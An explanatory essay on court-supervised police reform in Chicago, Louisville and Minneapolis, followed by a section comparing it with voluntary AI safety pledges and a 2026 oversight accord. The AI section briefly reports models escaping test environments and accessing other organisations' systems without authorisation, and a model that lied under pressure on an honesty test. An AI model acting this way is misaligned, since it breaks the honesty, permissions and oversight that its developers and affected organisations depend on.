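Chicago's decree also exists without the Justice Department's support, which suggests that a state can bring a police department under court supervision when the federal government won't. Federal investigators published their findings a week before Barack Obama left office. Mayor Rahm Emanuel then proposed a monitor without a court order, activists sued, and in August 2017 Illinois Attorney General Lisa Madigan sued too, with Emanuel's support. A federal judge approved the resulting decree over the Trump administration's objections, according to Lehman, and it took effect in March 2019.

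Chicago missed 37 of its first 50 deadlines and met only 22 of the next 74. The monitors' latest results, published in October 2026, run to the end of June. Police1's *Chicago PD reaches preliminary compliance milestone with consent decree* (2026) reports preliminary compliance with 99% of the city's obligations, while WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026) reports full compliance with 32%. Both figures are correct because the monitors grade each of the decree's 609 paragraphs in stages.

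| Level | What the city has done | Paragraphs at this level | Paragraphs at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not yet met the first stage | 1% | |
| Preliminary | Finished a written policy | 25% | 99% |
| Secondary | Trained most officers on it | 41% | 73% |
| Full | Shown that officers follow it in practice | 32% | 32% |

Chicago has therefore made most of its progress in writing rules and teaching them. Putting them into practice has gone more slowly, though it has sped up. The city was in full compliance with only 23 paragraphs in mid-2022. WTTW News' *After 6 Years, CPD Now in Compliance With 16% of Consent Decree* reports that the share of paragraphs in full compliance rose from 9% to 16% in the second half of 2024. The decree was originally supposed to take five years, but at the average pace since mid-2024, the city would need about six more to comply fully with the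 rest. It must then stay in compliance for one or two years before the judge can release it.

The city has to prove that it complies, as Hickey (2026), the lead monitor, explains in *Independent Monitoring Report 13*. If the police department can't supply good enough data in time for her team to check it, the paragraph doesn't count toward the 32%, even if officers are behaving well. The figure therefore doesn't mean that officers break two-thirds of the rules. It also treats all paragraphs alike, although some require far more work than others.

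Even full compliance would show that the city had done everything in the decree, but not necessarily that policing had improved as a result, so monitors also have to assess outcomes.

One of Chicago's outcome measures is a survey that the monitors conduct every two years. Public trust in the police was 37% in 2020, 20% in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Over those years the city wrote and taught hundreds of new rules, and trust fell slightly overall. Trust is an imperfect guide to how officers behave, though. The first survey was finished before March 2020, and George Floyd's murder that May damaged the reputation of police across the country.

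The monitors say Chicago still lacks the staff to carry out the reforms. A study required by the decree found that the department should change how it assigns officers to the most violent areas, but six months after the study came out, the police were still working on a plan. The superintendent, Larry Snelling, retired in July 2026. Hickey called his retirement a test of whether the department's reforms are now "built into how it operates", a test that Pittsburgh failed in 2006.

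### Do the fees reward delay?

Monitors are paid for as long as a department falls short, and they judge whether it does. PORAC, the California police officers' association, argues that this gives them a reason to keep finding fault. It says monitors make up to $2 million a year, new requirements keep extending the work, and most recent decrees have lasted more than a decade. It puts the total cost at about $150 million in New Orleans, more than $200 million in Seattle and $700 million in Chicago's first six years.

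The monitors' fees are a small part of those totals. At $2 million a year, a monitor would earn $12 million in six years, less than 2% of Chicago's bill. The rest pays for things like training, staff and computer systems, some of which a well-run department would need anyway. The objection still stands, though, because if a monitor prolonged a decree to keep earning fees, the city would lose far more than the monitor gained.

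Judges decide when a decree ends, contrary to PORAC's claim that monitors do. Judge Orrick released Oakland in the same month that Warshaw, the monitor, reported the department had slipped. But judges rely heavily on monitors because they lack the time and expertise to read hundreds of police files themselves.

In 2021 the Justice Department issued new rules meant to reduce the conflict of interest, set out in its *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021). The rules require decrees to cap a monitor's annual fees, according to Route Fifty's *Justice Department Issues New Rules to Monitor Oversight of Police* (2021). A lead monitor may not work on another city's team at the same time, and the monitor's progress must be assessed after two to three years. Some monitors also charge a flat monthly fee or do part of the work for free.

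These measures help, but a cap limits how much the monitor earns each year, not the number of years, and the judge can allow a monitor to exceed it. A flat fee removes the temptation to bill extra hours, but the monitor still collects it until the decree ends. The rules also cover only the Justice Department's own agreements, so they would not have applied to Oakland's and don't apply to Chicago's.

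PORAC proposes a stricter limit, under which decrees would expire after five years unless the Justice Department proved in court that violations were continuing. That would push negotiators to concentrate on the most serious problems, an advantage over a decree with 609 paragraphs. But it would also have ended Oakland's oversight around 2008, years before a judge had to take over the 2016 investigation, and it would give a city that disliked its decree a reason to wait for it to expire.

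PORAC also wants monitors to disclose their financial interests, spend at least 40% of their working time in the city, and face removal for bias or a profit motive. The first two proposals have few drawbacks. The third is risky because it would let the attorney general, who is a party to the case and may want the decree to fail, set up the process for removing a monitor. In Cleveland, within about a year, the Justice Department went from defending the monitor to asking the judge to end the decree.

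### Measures a department can meet without changing

The most detailed complaint about monitoring is The Appeal's *My Year As A New Orleans Consent Decree Insider*, by an anthropologist who worked as an auditor in the city's police department from July 2016 to July 2017, having told officials of plans to write about it. The auditors checked the department's progress under the decree before and alongside the court's monitors. On the anthropologist's first day, a manager said that the auditors and the police were "all on the same team".

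The decree required police to rebuild trust with Black residents. Measures of this included whether each police district could produce two photographs a month of officers with members of the public and whether it held regular public meetings. According to the auditor, the meetings mostly attracted people who wanted more police.

Other measures looked more rigorous but left out the hard cases. Officers turned on their body cameras more than 97% of the time when required, but the rule exempted most higher-ranking officers and those working for private patrols. Software meant to flag violent officers compared them with colleagues in their own unit, so it would flag nobody in a unit where everyone was violent. If an officer's written reason for a search was not lawful, a supervisor could send the form back to be rewritten, and the auditors assessed the final version. So the paperwork could become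 lawful without any change in whom the police searched.

This account comes from one writer, who opposes consent decrees and wants cities to use alternatives to the police. It concerns the department's internal auditors more than the court's monitors, though the writer says the monitors helped design the measures. But the camera and search examples don't depend on the writer's opinions. They show flaws in how the measures worked, and a police department that wanted to look good would have had good reason not to fix them.

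A better choice of measures can solve part of this. Baltimore's decree has the monitor track how often searches turn up weapons or drugs. An officer can rewrite the reason for a search, but that doesn't change whether the search found anything. If the share of successful searches rises, officers are probably choosing more carefully whom to search.

### Did police conduct in Chicago improve?

Lehman argues that even an honest monitor may not change much. Killings by Chicago police had fallen before the decree began, and the other figures Lehman collected changed little afterwards. Reports of force fell 12%, from an average of 381 a month to 337, but most of the drop came after the pandemic began, when police also made far fewer stops and arrests. Complaints against officers rose from 80 or 90 a week to just over 100, perhaps only because the city had a new complaints office. In a separate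 monthly survey, residents' trust in the police rose from 5.8 to 5.9 out of 10.

Lehman suggests two explanations. Either Chicago had already made the important changes before 2019, in which case the decree was redundant, or the police did not want to change and the decree couldn't make them.

Lehman acknowledges that, with no comparison group, nobody can tell whether things would have been worse without the decree, but replies that a decree should improve policing, not just stop it from getting worse. This reply is weak because preventing a decline is also a benefit. A bigger problem is that Lehman's figures end in early 2023, when the city had put hardly any of the decree fully into practice. The figures are good evidence that four years of writing policies and training officers did little for residents, which is a serious criticism given the cost, but they can't show what happens once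 officers follow the rules.

Chicago's early changes also came partly from outside pressure. One of the largest, an 80% fall in street stops between 2016 and 2019, followed a 2015 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, a civil rights group rather than a monitor.

Evidence from many cities is somewhat more favorable to monitors. Goh's study found 29% fewer deaths than expected in departments with a monitor, but Lehman points out that the result is not statistically significant without New York. For Chicago, the next evidence will be the monitors' fourth survey of residents, due by the end of 2026. It will be the first since the city put more than a quarter of the decree fully into practice.

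## Louisville and Minneapolis: two cities after federal oversight was dropped in 2025

Chicago's decree survived a hostile Justice Department because a state attorney general had sued. In May 2025, the Justice Department abandoned the reform agreements it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville, Kentucky. Minneapolis had similar protection through a separate agreement with the state of Minnesota, which a state judge can enforce, while Louisville had only its mayor's promise. The same nonprofit, Effective Law Enforcement for All (ELEFA), checks progress in both cities, so the comparison is unusually close.

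### The withdrawal

Both federal cases followed killings in 2020. In March, Louisville officers broke down Breonna Taylor's apartment door at night and shot her dead after her boyfriend, who took them for robbers, fired once. In May, a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd. In 2023 federal investigators concluded that Louisville police discriminated against Black residents, misused police dogs and carried out invalid search warrants. They found that Minneapolis police routinely used excessive force and discriminated against Black and Native American residents. Both cities had agreed to consent decrees, but no judge had approved either one when Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

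On May 21, 2025, the Justice Department announced that it would ask courts to dismiss both cases. It also retracted its findings about these two police departments and six other agencies. The Marshall Project's *As Trump Abandons Police Reforms, These Local Officials Vow to Press On* reports that the department accused its predecessors of "wrongly equating statistical disparities with intentional discrimination" and called decrees expensive micromanagement. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, described them as a "failed experiment".

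The objection about disparities is reasonable, and Cleveland's monitor made a similar point, but it doesn't apply to the findings about force, dogs and warrants, which don't depend on comparing racial groups. The objection about cost is stronger. The agreement covering the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, has cost more than $350 million. A second decree was also harder to justify in Minneapolis, which was already under a court order.

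Politicians in Phoenix called the withdrawal vindication, and Louisiana's governor praised it. But the mayors of Louisville and Minneapolis promised to carry out the federal reforms anyway, so these cities are a favorable test of what a department will do without federal enforcement.

### Louisville's first attempt

Louisville had made a similar promise before. In 2015 its police department adopted the recommendations of President Obama's national task force on policing, and the next year the White House honored the city as a model. By February 2017 the department claimed in internal documents to have completed 351 reforms.

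Reporters from two news organizations later spent a year checking those claims, and Louisville Public Media's *The model city* (2021) describes what they found. The department said it had an early-warning system for problem officers, but it had never put one into use. The task force recommended that outsiders investigate police shootings, and the department marked this "already implemented" while its own unit went on investigating them. The department also rewrote its use-of-force policy ten times in five years without properly training officers on the changes.

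Some of the reforms were real. Most officers got body cameras, and reports of force declined after 2015. But Louisville had 117 homicides in 2016, its most in decades, and commanders moved officers out of neighborhood beats and into citywide units that relied on aggressive traffic stops. Michael Sullivan, a deputy chief who had helped run the reforms, later conceded that the department had not done enough to check whether new policies changed anything.

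In 2016 the task force's director visited Louisville and warned against using tear gas and armored vehicles at protests. When protests over Taylor's death began in May 2020, police used tear gas on each of the first five nights.

### The Community Commitment

Louisville Mayor Craig Greenberg announced a plan called the Community Commitment on the day the Justice Department withdrew. The 214-page plan carries over much of the abandoned decree, and the city hired ELEFA to monitor it. The monitor's contract is renewable each year for up to five years, according to the Louisville Metro Police Department (2025), so the city can end the monitoring by letting the contract lapse.

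Louisville's plan leaves out two important parts of the decree. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2026 that the plan provides only for more talks if the monitor and the police disagree. Under the decree, a judge would have settled the dispute. The city also dropped a requirement that officers give warnings for minor offenses, such as littering or dark window tinting, unless they could explain why a warning was not enough. Federal investigators had found that Louisville police cited Black drivers for minor violations nearly twice as often as white drivers. Police Chief Paul Humphrey said the requirement was not in the interest of the city or its officers, and that training already taught them how to handle such offenses. He may be right, but under a decree the city would have had to persuade a judge of that.

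The Metro Council endorsed the federal recommendations in a resolution in June 2025, and Louisville Public Media (2025) reported on the debate that month. By November 2026 the council had not passed the Community Commitment itself, according to The Louisville Focal's *Louisville's Police Reform Plan Lags* (2026). Local advocates want the council to put the main reforms into an ordinance so that a later mayor could not simply drop them.

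The department was meant to finish reviewing its policies in 13 areas during 2026. With about six weeks of the year left, it had finished one, use of force. Two areas concerning search warrants were under review, review of a fourth was due to start soon, and the monitor had received no new drafts in the other nine. Sheree Briscoe Stewart, who leads ELEFA's work in Louisville, said the goal had been overambitious and that falling short in the first year is common. ELEFA also reported that the policy-writing unit was short-staffed.

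Progress was slowest on mental health. The city waited until it had hired the monitor and written an implementation plan to convene a council to review how police respond to people in crisis. The council first met in March 2026, ten months after the mayor's announcement. Four days later, police answered a call about Katelyn Hall, a 28-year-old with bipolar disorder who had locked herself in her bathroom and, according to her roommate, cut her wrists. Officers talked to her for about six minutes before starting to force the door. When Hall came out holding a piece of broken toilet, two officers shot and killed her within five seconds.

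Federal investigators had warned in 2023 that Louisville officers often failed to give people in crisis enough time. Humphrey argued that one shooting was a poor basis for judging a department that answered 3,200 mental health calls in 2025, about eight of which ended in an injury. His point about frequency is fair, but in August 2026, five months after Hall's death, the monitor reported that the mental health reforms were at the "earliest stage" and needed "urgent attention", according to the local television station WDRB (2026). Greenberg and Humphrey agreed that the work was a priority and said more training and new policies were coming.

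### A watchdog the police can ignore

Louisville also has an inspector general, Ed Harness, who investigates complaints against the police. In November 2026 Harness told a conference of police oversight officials that the department could ignore his recommendations because nobody has the authority to settle disagreements between them. The Louisville Focal's *Louisville's police watchdog says LMPD can ignore his findings* (2026) reports that he wants an ordinance requiring the police to respond and an independent arbiter for disputes. Betsy Ruhe, a council member, said that the mayor always sides with the police when the two disagree.

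Harness's office had recommended that the department forbid officers from retaliating against members of the public. The department adopted a rule against retaliation, but it applies only after someone has filed a complaint. An officer who writes a ticket because a driver talked back would not break it.

A larger dispute followed in the summer of 2026. A data firm that the police had hired for $350,000 found that officers searched Black drivers 2.3 times as often as white drivers. Harness demanded an immediate response, according to WDRB's *Inspector general calls for 'immediate action' after data showed racial disparity*. Humphrey disputed his conclusion, as Corsey reported in *LMPD searches Black drivers at more than twice the rate*. The department deserves credit for paying for the analysis, but with no arbiter to settle the dispute, the chief's view prevails by default.

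### Minneapolis's own rule, and George Floyd

In 2016 Minneapolis police adopted a rule that officers must stop, or try to stop, any colleague they see using force that is inappropriate or no longer needed. Following it might have saved George Floyd's life. The department wrote the rule without a court order, and it was specific enough for anyone to tell when an officer had broken it.

On May 25, 2020, Derek Chauvin, an officer with 19 years' experience, knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes while Floyd lay handcuffed and face down in the street. Three other officers were there, and none of them pulled him off. Thomas Lane asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side, but Chauvin left him where he was. J. Alexander Kueng checked for a pulse and could not find one. Tou Thao kept back bystanders, who were pleading with the officers to stop. Minneapolis fired all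 four the next day. A state jury convicted Chauvin of murder in 2021, and in 2022 a federal jury convicted Kueng and Thao of violating Floyd's rights by failing to intervene.

Lane and Kueng were in their first week as full officers, and Chauvin had been Kueng's training officer. The rule therefore depended on the most junior people present overruling the most senior. It was also hard to enforce, because an officer who stands by creates no report to review. New York's 1972 shooting rule worked partly because officers had to report every shot and a board reviewed each one. In 2017, when the Minneapolis rule was already in effect, Chauvin pinned a 14-year-old boy under his knee for about 17 minutes. Three years later, he was still on the force and training recruits.

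One death doesn't show that the rule never worked, because successful interventions may also go unrecorded. Nobody knows how often Minneapolis officers stopped a colleague between 2016 and 2020.

Outside enforcement came quickly after Floyd's death. The Minnesota Department of Human Rights opened an investigation on June 1, and a week later the city agreed to a temporary court order that banned chokeholds. The order also made officers who failed to intervene subject to the same discipline as the officer using force.

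### The state's court order

Minnesota found in 2022 that Minneapolis and its police had probably engaged in a pattern of race discrimination. The city negotiated a settlement, which a county judge made a court order in July 2023. The state and the city chose ELEFA from 20 applicants as independent evaluator, and the Minnesota Department of Human Rights' *Independent Evaluator* describes it as independent of both. ELEFA has to approve the police department's new policies and training. It can earn up to $1.5 million a year, the Minnesota Star Tribune reported.

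ELEFA's fourth report, published in June 2026, covered the six months through March. The clearest success was a new use-of-force policy, which took effect on January 1, 2026, after department-wide training. Complaint handling was the clearest failure. City of Minneapolis' *Updates related to the Minnesota Department of Human Rights Settlement Agreement* (2026) acknowledges that, after at least two years of work, the department had made "no meaningful progress" on its backlog of misconduct cases.

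On June 10 the Minneapolis police backlog of internal affairs complaints included 87 cases more than two years old, according to the Miami Herald's *Backlog of Internal Affairs complaints hinders Minneapolis police reform efforts* (2026). Supervisors were reviewing 55 of them, and 21 were awaiting the chief's decision. The chief was supposed to decide each case within 30 days but took closer to four months on average. Later that month the evaluator found that the department had often wrongly sent misconduct cases to coaching, a mild alternative to discipline, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis misused police coaching* (2026).

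City officials called their original deadlines far too ambitious. They said they were hiring an outside firm to help with the reviews and had asked ELEFA to assess how many investigators they needed. A federal immigration operation had also pulled police and city staff away from the reforms for roughly 12 weeks of the reporting period. Officials cited this as a reason for the delays, and the evaluator accepted it. A newer report, covered in *Minneapolis police reforms report* (Glover, 2026), again described some progress, but training was behind schedule and major parts of the work were unfinished.

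### The same monitor under two arrangements

| | Louisville | Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | City's own plan, May 2025 | State settlement and court order, July 2023 |
| Who chose the monitor | The city | The city and the state |
| If the monitor and police disagree | More talks | A state judge can decide |
| Who can change the terms | The city | The court |
| New policy on force | Review complete by November 2026 | In effect, with officers trained, from January 2026 |

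Minneapolis has not moved clearly faster than Louisville under its court order. Its force policy took effect 21 months after ELEFA started work there and 30 months after the judge signed the order. Louisville finished reviewing its force policy within 18 months of announcing its plan, though officers must still learn and follow it. The Sahan Journal reported that, at the time of Minneapolis's first progress report, the city attorney said the city was not yet compliant in many things. Comparing the two cities' totals would be misleading because Louisville's monitor counts whole policy areas, while Minneapolis's evaluator lists individual policies.

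Court deadlines can also move. In September 2024 the parties in Minneapolis asked the judge to reset the agreement's start date from July 2023 to March 2024, when ELEFA began work. The judge agreed five days later, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Minnesota Department of Human Rights investigation*. But the city needed the state's agreement and a judge's signature, and the change is on the public record, whereas Louisville can miss its 2026 target without anyone's approval.

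ELEFA's legal independence in Minneapolis did not guarantee that it would speak plainly. In its January 2026 report, it blamed delays partly on poor communication by police leaders but said the problem was not a lack of commitment, according to the Northeaster, a community newspaper. In May, Mayor Jacob Frey urged the council to reappoint Chief Brian O'Hara, warning that removing him could "unravel" the reforms. O'Hara resigned under pressure that month. ELEFA's leader, David Douglass, said publicly only after the resignation that some of the failures in earlier reports were directly attributable to O'Hara. Council members and residents could have used that information while deciding whether to keep him. In Louisville, ELEFA criticized the mental health work in its first report, even though the city can decline to renew its contract.

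The court order matters most if Minneapolis loses interest in reform, because Minnesota's human rights department can take the city back to court, while Louisville's monitor can only publish another report. In June 2026, the department's commissioner, Rebecca Lucero, said she was "not comfortable" with where the reforms stood (MPR News, *'I'm not comfortable with where things are'*, 2026).

### The ACLU's review of force

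In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union published a review of hundreds of police use-of-force reports from four places where the Biden Justice Department had found unconstitutional policing, including Louisville and Minneapolis. According to Sanders, the reviewers found officers still misusing Tasers, using excessive force on people in mental health crises, and failing to review force properly.

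In Minneapolis, officers repeatedly shocked a man with a Taser after he complied. In Louisville, an officer on a mental health call broke a man's car window while a colleague pointed a gun at the man. He drew a knife only after the colleague pulled him out, and officers then hit him with a baton and shocked him seven times. Other Louisville officers struck people who were already in handcuffs.

ProPublica separately examined nearly 50 Louisville incidents from December 2024 to April 2025, using records the ACLU had first obtained. In more than half, it found conduct that federal investigators had criticized in 2023 as either violating people's rights or needing improvement. This category is broad, including both poor reviews by supervisors and choke holds. In one case, an officer took a handcuffed man to the ground after the man spat at the officer, and the department's reviewers judged the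 force appropriate.

The police wrote these reports themselves, so they are hard to dismiss as hostile accounts. They are strong evidence against the Justice Department's claim that oversight was "factually unjustified", because the problems were still occurring months before the department withdrew. However, the ACLU campaigns and sues over police misconduct, and its examples don't show how common the abuses were or whether they had become rarer since 2023.

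The records can't show the effect of withdrawing federal oversight, because they date mainly from late 2024 and early 2025. At that time, Louisville had not yet announced its plan. Minneapolis was already under its state court order, which had not prevented the misconduct, but its new force policy was still months away. Greenberg's spokesperson says the Louisville department is in a "much better place" than three years ago. Testing that claim and the effect of the withdrawal would require a similar review of force reports from after May 2025.

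## What AI companies promised governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026

Louisville's mayor made a public promise of police reform that no judge can enforce. AI companies made the same kind of promise to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026, with no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul summit, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
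| Signatories | 15 companies, plus Apple a year later | 16 companies | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them, among other things | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Set up internal controls and have insiders, an auditor and the board check them |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor that each company hires |

### Eight commitments in 2023

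In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model. The other five commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and audio, publish what models can and can't do, research AI's harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

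The original text of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it did not define what would count as keeping one. The White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies against them. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

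One indicator comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies promised "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. To pass, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. The researchers searched each company's documents, using an AI search tool to find any they had missed, and scored the company 1 if they found this evidence and 0 if they did not. Google and Inflection passed because both made safety reviews part of a model's launch and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, got 0.

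Companies met an average of 16 of the 30 indicators (53.3%), although the published paper's abstract gives 54%. OpenAI met the most, with 25 (83.3%), and Apple the fewest, with 4 (13.3%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Security of model weights was the weakest area. Its three indicators were secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Eleven companies met none of these, Amazon and Google met one, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two, for an average of 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which would be the figure if Palantir had met all three instead of none.

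### What a low score means

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well, disclose nothing about it and score zero. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so companies can disclose something about their security without helping thieves.

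Companies not disclosing what they do is a poor explanation for other low scores. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight got zero. A reward program works best when outsiders know about it, so a company that has never mentioned one probably doesn't have one.

Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made images and audio, many because they made no such models. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

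Chicago's monitors also count missing data as a failure, but Chicago has a legal duty to supply it, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to post.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because there are no scores from before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

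The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would prove a company had kept them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. They also want pledges to fit the companies that sign them, since some of those that promised to guard model weights mostly don't develop models.

### Seoul, 2024: on time, late and missing

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and then to follow it. The framework had to include the levels of risk at which the company would take precautions.

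Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February, the month of the deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft that month, but it was largely placeholders. The full version came out in August, six months late, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

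The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its old name, Zhipu, still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. The index also urged the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

xAI's framework did contain a rule definite enough for outsiders to spot a breach. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. A narrow pass is not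 suspicious in itself, but xAI had set the limit and also decided which models it covered. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, so the thresholds were in effect not binding.

Google's rule is vaguer, so the dispute about it is harder to settle. Its framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

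The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for its Deep Think upgrade. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done more tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the public had probably been using an unannounced new model for those seven days while Google cited the old model's evaluations.

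That inference rests mainly on timing, and Google may well have run the extra tests. But a score that more than doubles is hard to describe as anything but a material increase. Users also could not check which model they were using or what the tests had found.

### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It grades companies in an index published about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is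 worth 2.0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in previous edition | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

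Four of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade than before, and only Meta got a higher one. Companies did worst at planning for the most extreme risks, such as humans losing control of AI, and none got more than a D+ in that area.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". These companies published fuller frameworks in the same period, so a count of published frameworks would have shown only progress.

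Companies have a reason to attach that condition, since a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and the world may be no safer if a less careful company takes the lead. But if every company waits for the others, none will pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that companies now calling for a joint pause have not specified what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

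The institute is not a neutral judge. In May 2026 its representative Anthony Aguirre welcomed a White House plan for more oversight as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the seven reviewers were already known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and whether it took part in the institute's own survey. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

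The four companies that didn't answer the survey also got the four lowest scores. Perhaps secretive companies are less careful, or perhaps silence lowered their scores, as it did in Wang and colleagues' study. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing a company's old framework with its new one.

### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models accessing other organizations' systems without authorization. The accord itself is one page long. It calls for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026),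 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
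3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The accord creates no legal requirements, so the government can't punish a company for skipping a layer. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that companies would comply out of self-interest. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also expected the companies to police each other. Rivals have a motive to expose each other's lapses, but they see little of each other's internal testing, where most of these checks take place.

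The accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the White House published dates it had agreed on with the companies, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The list names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
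| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for its technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

These are all process measures, which a company can meet by hiring people, publishing a plan, writing standards and holding a meeting. Cleveland satisfied its 2004 agreement in much the same way, by setting up a team to investigate shootings. Meeting the measures won't show whether the controls stop a model from breaking into someone else's computers. The auditors might find that out, but they have no deadline. The dates are still an improvement on 2023, when the signatories agreed to no timetable and no outside check.

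### The case for voluntary pledges

Supporters of voluntary pledges value their speed. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people described the 2023 commitments as a good first step. They said the commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in action. The 2026 accord went from signatures to dated obligations in about nine weeks, and Congress rarely writes a law that quickly.

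Companies also know their own systems best. Gallagher, a critic of the current arrangement, accepts that this was a reasonable argument for letting them lead. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that technologists should define the best standards because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define them.

Voluntary rules can also become law. California and New York have already passed laws built on frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily, and the accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into laws or regulations. But the same White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Voluntary rules therefore look much less likely to become federal law than state law.

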